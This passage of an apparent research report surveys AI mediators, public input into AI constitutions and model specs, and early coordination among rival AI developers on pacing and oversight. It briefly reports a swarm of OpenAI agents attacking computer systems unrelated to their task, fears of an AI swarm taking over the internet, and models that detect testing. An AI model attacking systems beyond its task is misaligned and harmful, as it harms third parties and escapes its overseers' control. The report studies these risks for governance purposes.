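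Next, language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the selected answers into short statements, keeping the participants' wording where possible. According to Konya and colleagues, this took a few hours, while negotiating such a text among several parties can take months. Native speakers and representatives of the different sides reviewed the results. Everyone then voted on the final statements, without AI estimates. The table shows the five demands the participants addressed to world leaders.

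| Demand | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% |
| International fund to lay the foundations of a lasting solution | 93% |
| Place for civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |

The ceasefire and hostage release ranked first. Participants also agreed on five messages to people in the region. The least popular of these messages, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had at least 84% support in every group.

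The organisers put the demands into a joint letter for briefings and advocacy. They had chosen the topic partly because the Alliance already acts as a go-between for civil society and governments. Konya and colleagues do not report whether any government responded to the letter or acted on it.

These participants had far more at stake than Tessler and colleagues' volunteers, but they were not principals in the sense ARCHES uses. They could not order a ceasefire or release a hostage, and other people would have to carry out their demands. They had also chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is a poor guide to what the wider public or the two governments would accept. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and it had no comparison group to show what the AI contributed.

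Konya and colleagues warn, as the Habermas Machine's designers do, that methods based on agreement tend to favour bland statements, which may be too vague to base a peace agreement on. The demand for a ceasefire is fairly specific, but it leaves out who would monitor the ceasefire and what would happen if one side broke it. Rivals would probably fight hardest over details like these.

Other dialogues have come closer to people with power. Konya and colleagues report that the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform, including one in support of ceasefire negotiations in Libya. But participants with more power may have more to gain by misrepresenting what they want.

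### Why honesty is expensive

Anonymity let the peacebuilders speak more freely. A company on a committee of five could not stay anonymous, and what it says about its beliefs may affect the deal it gets.

Suppose that Bob is still 90% sure the first cake is green, but tells Alice he is only 50% sure. If that were true, a bet that gives the winner every cake would be worth 15 to him, less than the 20 he gets from splitting them. He therefore asks for half a cake every second week if he loses, which would raise the bet's value to 20 under his stated forecast. Alice, who is 90% sure the cake is red, accepts because she expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 from this bet. Bob actually expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28. Compared with the winner-takes-all bet, he gains one point by pretending to be unsure, and Alice loses 4.5. Critch lists this kind of problem among those his theorem does not solve, and adds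 that people may also exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

Critch and Krueger hoped that rules like those of a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction would make honesty worthwhile. In the simplest version, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who bids less than the item is worth to them cannot lower the price they pay, and risks losing an item they would gladly have bought.

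Such rules are harder to use between two rivals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a seller who would accept anything above $1 and a buyer who would pay up to $2. If they agree to split the difference between the limits they state, and both are honest, the price is $1.50. But if the buyer claims a limit of $1.20 to get a lower price and the seller claims $1.80 to get a higher one, no price satisfies both claims, and a deal that would have helped both falls through.

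Under auction-style rules, the buyer could pay the seller's stated limit, $1, while the seller receives the buyer's stated limit, $2. Neither could then get a better price by lying, but someone else would have to supply the missing dollar. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises their result, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if it must also reward honesty, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and do without outside money. A more capable AI mediator would not remove this limit, because it comes from the parties' incentives. A government or foundation could in principle subsidise an agreement between AI developers, but the cost might be enormous.

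Confidentiality can still help. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, studied disputes between sovereign states, where nobody can enforce a settlement. A weak state has good reason to hide its weakness, since a strong opponent who knew of it would demand more. They showed that a mediator can be as effective as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions, if the mediator's recommendations do not reveal to the strong state that its opponent is weak. A company losing an AI race would be in much the same position as the weak state.

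In a laboratory test of this theory, the mediator was a computer that followed fixed rules. People were more willing to admit weakness to it in confidence than to their opponent directly, but this greater honesty did not lead to peace more often.

### AI mediators in negotiations

Lawyers have begun to propose language models for the confidential role. *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) describes a "bargainer's dilemma", in which companies get inefficient contracts because each withholds information to protect its position. The paper recommends an AI intermediary that takes in both sides' private information and proposes terms without necessarily revealing either side's information to the other.

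People seem willing to trust such a system to some extent. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI mediator spoke privately with negotiators before they met the other side. Their average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47, while average trust among people who spoke to a human mediator rose from 3.09 to 3.73. The study had only 20 people in the AI group and 18 in the human group. Trust was also self-reported, and someone can trust a mediator without telling it everything.

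Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation during the dispute itself. They asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball shirt. The two had also posted hostile reviews of each other. GPT-4o always played the customer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Before the argument, each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and an apology to show how much each issue mattered to them. The mediator could see both sides' point allocations.

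This information lets a mediator find trades. The customer gave 57 points to the refund and only 14 to keeping the bad review online. A seller who cared more about the review than the money could offer a refund in exchange for its removal, leaving both better off. GPT-5 suggested significantly more trade-offs than the human mediators and was better at reducing negative emotion. It may also have helped people find better deals when their priorities differed, but the evidence was only marginally significant.

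The experiment cannot show whether sellers told the mediator their true priorities. Hale and Gratch paid them a bonus for achieving what they had said was important, which gave them a reason to stick to their stated priorities but no reason to state them honestly. A seller could have earned more by assigning points to whatever the customer seemed likely to concede. When sellers stated their priorities again afterwards, their answers correlated only moderately with their first ones (0.58, where 1 would mean the same order). Some may have changed their minds during the argument, and others may have answered carelessly or strategically the first time.

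A better test would give each person a secret payoff, let them describe it to the mediator in their own words, and compare the description with the actual payoff. Researchers could then see whether people lied less to an AI than to a human mediator or to their opponent, and whether they learned to lie more with practice. Practice could matter a great deal for companies bargaining over an AI system, since they could rehearse against a copy of the mediator.

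Honest disclosure matters because mediation depends on it more than direct negotiation does. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared the two approaches in 30 simulated markets, using AI agents in place of people. When the mediator had complete information about what each side valued, its proposals came close to the greatest possible total gain. When it had little or only rough information, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn about each other by exchanging offers, while the mediator had only the information it started with. The two set-ups also differed in instructions and goals, so information may not explain the whole difference in results. But if people behave similarly, two companies that tell a mediator very little might do better to negotiate without one.

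## Public input into the rules an AI system follows

Two AI companies have asked groups of people how an AI system should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI changed some of its published rules after surveying about 1,000 people around the world. In both projects, people's answers could change what an AI system does, whereas the volunteers who used the Habermas Machine and the peacebuilders in Konya and colleagues' dialogue agreed on texts that no AI system had to follow. Both projects therefore come closer to what ARCHES proposed, but the companies kept the final decision.

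### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic uses a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model uses them to choose between possible replies. Further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. By 2023 a small group of developers had put together the constitution for Claude, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

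Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried letting the public write an AI system's constitution. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily in race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. This excluded people who pay no attention to AI but may still be affected by it.

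Participants knew that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. They used a version of Polis, an online tool where people add short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and let people add their own only after 30 votes, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

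The researchers then reduced the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, abusive statements, and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do.

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. To find statements that both groups liked, the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

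$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score for each statement $s$ is the product of the estimated shares of people in each group $g$ who agree with it. Suppose one group has 200 people and the other 100. If 98% of the large group and 70% of the small one support a statement, 89% of people support it overall, but its score is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores higher, at 0.74.

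Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, between the two scores in the example. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement does protect the smaller group, but not a minority scattered across both. If a tenth of each group opposed a rule and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.81 and go into the constitution. There was fairly little conflict, since the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing on a typical statement was about 75 percentage points. However, the method leaves out disputed statements, so it doesn't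 help overseers who have to decide the disputed questions.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. By their count, about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

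The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both saw no clear difference in helpfulness and only a borderline one in harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

Some of the differences fit the public's interest in objectivity. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model refused political survey questions more often. As a result, its answers were slightly less similar to those of both liberal and conservative Americans. People can want an AI system to stay out of politics even if its answers then resemble their own less.

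The experiment did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict. Both gaps would matter a great deal to rivals sharing a system, because an agreed rule is of little use to them if neither can check that the system obeys it.

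### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic used at least one idea from the experiment in a commercial product. It said in its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution, which mostly explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models as authors.

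In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that the new document does not mention the 2023 experiment. He argues that Anthropic had proved that public input works and then ignored the evidence, and he reads the 50% overlap between the two constitutions as 50% divergence. "Ignored" is too strong given the disability principle, and many of the differences were in emphasis rather than direct conflicts. Still, there is little sign that Anthropic has since used a public vote to write the constitution of a model it sells.

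Anthropic has also consulted the public in looser ways. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it reported that an AI interviewer had asked tens of thousands of Claude users about their hopes and fears in December 2025. In May 2026 it described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. Such conversations can reveal concerns that a vote on short statements would miss. But a company has much more freedom to decide how to act on an interview about hopes and fears than on a list of rules with scores attached.

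### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI compared the existing document with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant saw between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good reply and could add their own. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Where its ranking differed from the participants', the rules might need to change.

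On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the larger gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model could have matched participants for other reasons, because the company had already trained it on data about human preferences.

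OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. One was automated: a reasoning model suggested edits and tested which ones brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against the participants' written explanations. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed.

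Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the report, the decisions included the following.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |
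| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |

The adopted change mainly clarified something the Model Spec already allowed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Later work in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released about 15,000 criteria that participants had earlier rated and written for 986 requests (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). They also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request.

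To test whether the criteria captured people's preferences, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new participants, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. Of two replies, individuals preferred the one that met more of the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria agreed with the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. They are therefore a moderately good guide to a group's preferences but a poor guide to any one member's.

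The shorter version can also hide disagreement. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither criterion appears in the shorter version. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often favours the dominant perspectives among participants, and say the criteria represent those participants, not OpenAI.

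In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company said it writes the document and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

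### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) describes a way to preserve a disagreement like the one about Senegal. A language model produces a slate, a short list of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine instead searches for one text that the whole group can endorse.

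Suppose 100 people say how a chatbot should handle questions about immigration. Sixty want it to present both sides, 20 want it to give facts without arguments, and 20 want it to decline to answer. Picking the five most popular statements could produce five variations on presenting both sides. A proportional slate, in which each statement represents 20 people, would have three statements for presenting both sides, one for giving only facts, and one for declining.

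The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, protects any group large enough to deserve a statement of its own. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, the procedure divides the people as equally as possible among the statements. The slate fails if there is a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, a possible statement $\alpha$ and a rating $\theta$ such that

$$u_i(\alpha)\ \geq\ \theta\ >\ u_i(\omega(i))\quad\text{for every person } i \text{ in } S$$

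Here $\omega(i)$ is the statement assigned to person $i$, and $u_i$ is how highly that person rates a statement. In the example, $n/k$ is 20. If the slate had no statement about declining to answer, the 20 people who wanted one might each rate such a statement 9 out of 10 and their assigned statement 3. Any $\theta$ between 3 and 9 then shows that the slate is unfair to them.

To build a slate of five statements, the procedure looks for the one that some fifth of the people would like most, assigns it to them, and repeats with the rest. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the language model can find the best statement at each step and correctly predict how people would rate it.

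Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinions about abortion. Three of the five statements in the slate were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. Participants rated how well their assigned statement captured their view, and this slate scored higher than a comparison slate, although that one had also done well. Seventy-eight people thought the comparison slate represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only three rated it below "well".

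A slate can still mislead if a rare opinion gets as much space as a common one. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) therefore gives each view space in proportion to its support, so a view held by 90% of people gets 90% of the total length. This makes sense for describing public opinion, but it would be a poor rule for a safety committee, where one member may have seen a failed test that needs a full page to explain.

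A slate could in principle supply several sets of rules for an AI system, though the abortion pilot did not set any. OpenAI has suggested that future work might define multiple defaults for its models, each reflecting a different perspective. Multiple defaults could work for how a chatbot discusses religion, since different users can have different settings, but they would not work for deciding whether to shut down a system that several companies share.

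The method also adds little for small groups. A committee of five with five statements gets one statement per member. With two statements, the guarantee protects only subgroups of three or more, so the statements could omit the view of two members who objected to a release.

### Advice and authority

Participants in both companies' projects gave advice, but they had no power to make the company follow their decisions or to block the company's own. At Anthropic, researchers wrote the opening statements, set the cut-off and decided what to remove. At OpenAI, staff chose the requests and reviewed every proposed change. No participant could stop either company's system or override its actions.

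OpenAI was also least open to advice about its most important rules. The Model Spec ranks instructions, with the company's own above those of developers and users. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it would be less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of this ranking. The rules most relevant to catastrophic risk are presumably near the top, and Critch and Krueger wanted rivals to share control of such decisions.

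The questions also had little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI's requests mostly tested fairness, objectivity, empathy, explicit content and similar matters. The public's constitution for Anthropic included a principle, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that the model should choose the reply least likely to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. But a model that learns this by choosing between chat replies may not apply it when working as an agent with access to other computers. The principle also does not cover who may release a more powerful successor, or on what evidence.

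The refused proposal on political content suggests that giving the public more authority would not always make an AI system's rules more cautious. Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more tailored political content, which the company considered too risky. OpenAI noted that participants had judged individual replies without necessarily thinking about what could happen if millions of people used the same feature. They might have changed their minds after discussing this, but the project gave them no chance to.

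Tessler and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a "trilemma" identified by James Fishkin, in which large numbers of participants, an equal say for each, and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Anthropic's experiment gave 1,002 people equal votes, but they did not discuss the statements with one another. Citizens' assemblies allow much more discussion but are hard to scale up. A committee of rival AI developers would be small enough to deliberate carefully, so it would more likely struggle to agree on how much say each member should have.

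### A first step, or a substitute

Supporters can reasonably argue that authority has to start somewhere. Anthropic's experiment showed that a developer can train a model on rules the public chose without making it noticeably less capable. A company would now struggle to dismiss a government's demand for public rules as technically impossible, the excuse that worried Critch. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

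Advice can also affect decisions when the advisers have no formal veto. Tessler and colleagues cite the US system for allocating donor kidneys, where patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations that led to a new algorithm. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, which is one reason to want faster consultation tools.

Publishing the rules helps too. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that a public constitution lets people see what a company intends, object to it, tell a deliberate choice from a mistake, and decide which AI to use. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself. The pressure he describes, from customers and critics, can work on matters that users notice, such as a preachy chatbot. It is weaker when the danger falls mainly on people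 who are not customers, or when every company has the same reason to take a risk.

Abiri's main objection is that a company can be open about its rules without having the public's authorisation to make them. He thinks a thorough and thoughtful corporate document may even do harm by making questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. He wants public institutions to decide the principles. Citizens might help draft them, public bodies might interpret them in particular cases, and regulators might require companies to train their models accordingly.

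The objection seems right about legitimacy, but it is not a reason to avoid consulting the public. A company that consulted nobody would have no more authority from the public and would know less about what people want. Lawmakers or the company itself might, however, treat a survey as a substitute for outside control. A company could reduce that risk by committing in advance to adopt every rule that passes a published threshold, or by letting an independent panel veto changes. Neither company took either step in the projects described here.

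Even binding rules affect only the systems they cover. Claude's constitution applies to the general-access models, and Carlsmith acknowledges that it does not necessarily cover others, such as research models or models used internally. Abiri adds that Anthropic told TIME its models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, Anthropic's contract set those limits, and the constitution played no part.

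## Whether rival AI developers and governments use such tools

Critch and Krueger were more concerned with institutions that each have power over advanced AI and must decide something together than with a company that writes the rules for its own model and needs nobody else's agreement. Joint decision-making of this kind began on a small scale in 2026. Scientists and company staff from rival countries agreed on research priorities in Singapore, six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic started to discuss in public how to limit the speed of their own progress.

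A search found no documented use of an AI mediator in any of these processes. Companies and governments often negotiate in private, so they may have used one without saying so.

### Research priorities in Singapore

Singapore hosted a two-day scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) followed in July, with Casper and Mindermann as two of its lead writers. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Stuart Russell, who worked with Critch to prove the theorem on shared plans, sat on the steering committee.

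These people work for the rivals ARCHES was concerned with, but they contributed as individuals, and the report covers research priorities, not policy. For example, it recommends work on tests that remain valid when a model can detect it is being tested. It does not require their employers to fund that work or wait for the results.

The organisers also chose a subject on which it is easy to agree. According to Casper and Mindermann, sharing much of this research puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They report that the experts largely agreed, but do not explain in their summary how participants dealt with dissent. A harder test would be a question on which one side stands to lose, such as who should delay a release.

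### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has more powerful signatories. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the one-page text. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves the companies to police themselves.

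The signatories and the government disagreed on whether the accord was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord's reference to future "laws or regulations" is vague enough that people who want strict laws and people who want none can both accept it.

In a sense, the accord is the kind of plan called for in Direction 24, one that people can sign while still disagreeing. But it seems to have become that by leaving out the disputed part, as a mediator that maximises endorsement might. It also gives no company a say in what another builds. An independent board can restrain its own company, but competitors who fear that company's next model have no seat on it.

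### A common limit on progress

The most concrete exchange between rivals concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and be helpful. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

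Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. Both companies gave something up by publishing their figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thought sharing them was still worthwhile because the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

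The two companies have exchanged some of the reliable information sought in ARCHES without a mediator. Commitments are harder to secure. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would decide for itself whether to adopt the limits and, unless someone else checked, whether it had complied.

The companies disagree about how well loss would work as a limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's objections: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A limit on loss alone would also have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals, because they had roughly the same pretraining loss, even though they scored 127 and 149 on a general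 measure of capability.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, outside researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) They think this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow progress, partly because developers could game it. For example, a company could comply by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, since such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text.

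This looks like a good case for the service in Direction 23, because how well loss tracks danger is a factual question and both companies have relevant data. But the answer would affect them differently. A limit on pretraining would do less harm to whichever company was better at reinforcement learning, so each has a motive to favour the measure that hurts it least. So far they have argued by publishing posts in turn. A mediator could perhaps speed this up by asking both companies the same questions and pointing out which claims their data could test.

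### Who checks the promises

Pachocki and Kaplan were responding to a wider debate that Amodei had started in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

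Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as some banking supervisors have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warns that some useful agreements between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support, an obstacle Critch and Krueger had also foreseen.

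In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf questions whether the industry should set its own pace, especially when the man proposing it runs the company that is currently ahead. Amodei (2026) moved some way towards that position in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require evaluators and set speed limits. He also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

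Evaluators come closer than anyone else to the trusted third party in ARCHES. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival cannot check METR's conclusions and has to trust its judgement, as it would have to trust a mediator's.

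Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers outsiders three less sensitive kinds of figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures.

An AI system could in principle take over part of this work. Two companies might give it their confidential figures, and it would report only whether each had stayed within an agreed limit. It could then delete the data, whereas a human evaluator would remember it. But the companies would first have to agree on who builds and runs the system, and the most capable models belong to the companies under inspection.

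### Proposals for coordination tools

Several groups have argued for building AI tools for such situations. In their 2023 paper *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues began by observing that the most powerful systems in the world are still institutions such as governments and companies. Some of these institutions already use software to find out what large groups of people want, and AI could make that software much better. Konya and colleagues wanted to use it to steer powerful AI, ideally so that advances in AI would also improve the steering. Konya later tested part of the idea in a real conflict, working with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

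Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a broader case in 2025. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people worried about catastrophe should speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for the market to supply them. These uses include tools that help groups with different interests work together. The Future of Life Foundation took a similar view and ran a fellowship that year for people who wanted to build AI tools for reasoning and coordination.

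A paper and a fellowship can get tools built, but they don't show how rivals would behave when using them. A pilot on a real but modest dispute would be more informative. For instance, two developers could use an AI mediator to help them agree on the wording of a joint incident report, then say whether they would use the mediator again.

### Would aligned AI make this research unnecessary?

Critch argued in 2020 that researchers were neglecting problems involving several stakeholders because companies had little reason to pay for solving them. *John Maxwell's Shortform* summarises a podcast interview in which he explained why. A company that wants to sell an AI system has to make it do what its user wants, so Critch expected companies to solve that problem for commercial reasons. But nobody earns much from making many users and many systems safe together, and everyone involved can assume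 that someone else is responsible.

In his essay of the same year, Critch scored research areas by how neglected they were, with 10 the most neglected. The score for preference learning, which deals with single users, fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and he expected it to reach 0 by 2030. The score for computational social choice, which deals with groups, fell from 7 to 5 over the same five years, and he expected it to still be 4 in 2030.

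Critch thought that success in building AI for single users would make it urgent to work out how to oversee many systems at once. Companies that could build powerful, obedient AI would face economic and political pressure to sell it widely. The combined activity of these systems would then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He accepted that people could in principle agree to slow down instead, but doubted that existing legal norms were strong enough. Amodei's plan is an attempt at such an agreement.

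Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop preference learning, replied in the comments. He agreed that aligned AI would leave many important problems in the world, but asked which of them technical research could address. Existing institutions would also have AI, he argued, so if an aligned system can help people negotiate and draft agreements, a company or government could use one to bargain on its behalf. The worry that AI systems might represent people badly when they shape society seemed to him to be the familiar problem of aligning one system with one user.

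Christiano considered it very important to improve institutions, though he doubted computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted researchers to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society. AI mediation seems to be one such task, so he and Critch may have been closer on Directions 22 to 24 than their argument about social choice theory suggests.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make society safer, and could hasten a destructive outcome. He said a system also has to fit into society, by which he meant that outsiders can see how it works, that it benefits them and that it is fair. Otherwise, he said, people will fight over what it is doing. He thought systems with these properties were necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

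Suppose two AI companies each send a loyal and very capable AI system to negotiate a joint slowdown. Christiano is right that the two systems would supply most of the bargaining skill a mediator offers, and they might find better trades than human diplomats. But each would be as ready to bluff as its owner, and neither could make its owner's promise believable to the other side. To trust each other's promises, the companies need something both can inspect, which supports Critch's reply.

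It is weaker support for mediation research in particular. Critch rated interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10 each for their help to existential safety, one point above computational social choice. Interpretability research tries to make an AI system's reasoning understandable, and he suggested that its most important use might be to help competing institutions and nations cooperate, because they would no longer be opaque to one another.

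Another commenter doubted that the obstacle was technical. This person had worked for a medical equipment company. In that industry, a regulator can audit records of every step of development and block a product if the process is not good enough. Governments could impose the same rules on AI developers without waiting for new research.

### Why developers race

A mediator can correct mistaken beliefs, but whether this would slow a race depends on how much they contribute to it.

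Two companies, A and B, are competing for a market worth 100. If both hold back or both race, they share it equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows company A's expected payoff in each case.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 | 18 |
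| A races | 72 | 40 |

A and B each gain by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and expect 40 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had held back. Neither is mistaken about anything, so they would still race even if a mediator got them to agree on every fact and on a statement that racing is bad for both.

Beliefs about the risk matter when the risk is near the threshold where racing stops being worthwhile. In this example, the threshold is 37.5 percentage points added to the chance of catastrophe by each racing company. If the true figure were 45 and the companies believed it was 10, learning the truth would end the race. The threshold is much lower if a company's leaders care about more than lost revenue. If they count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, for example, it falls to about 2.8 points.

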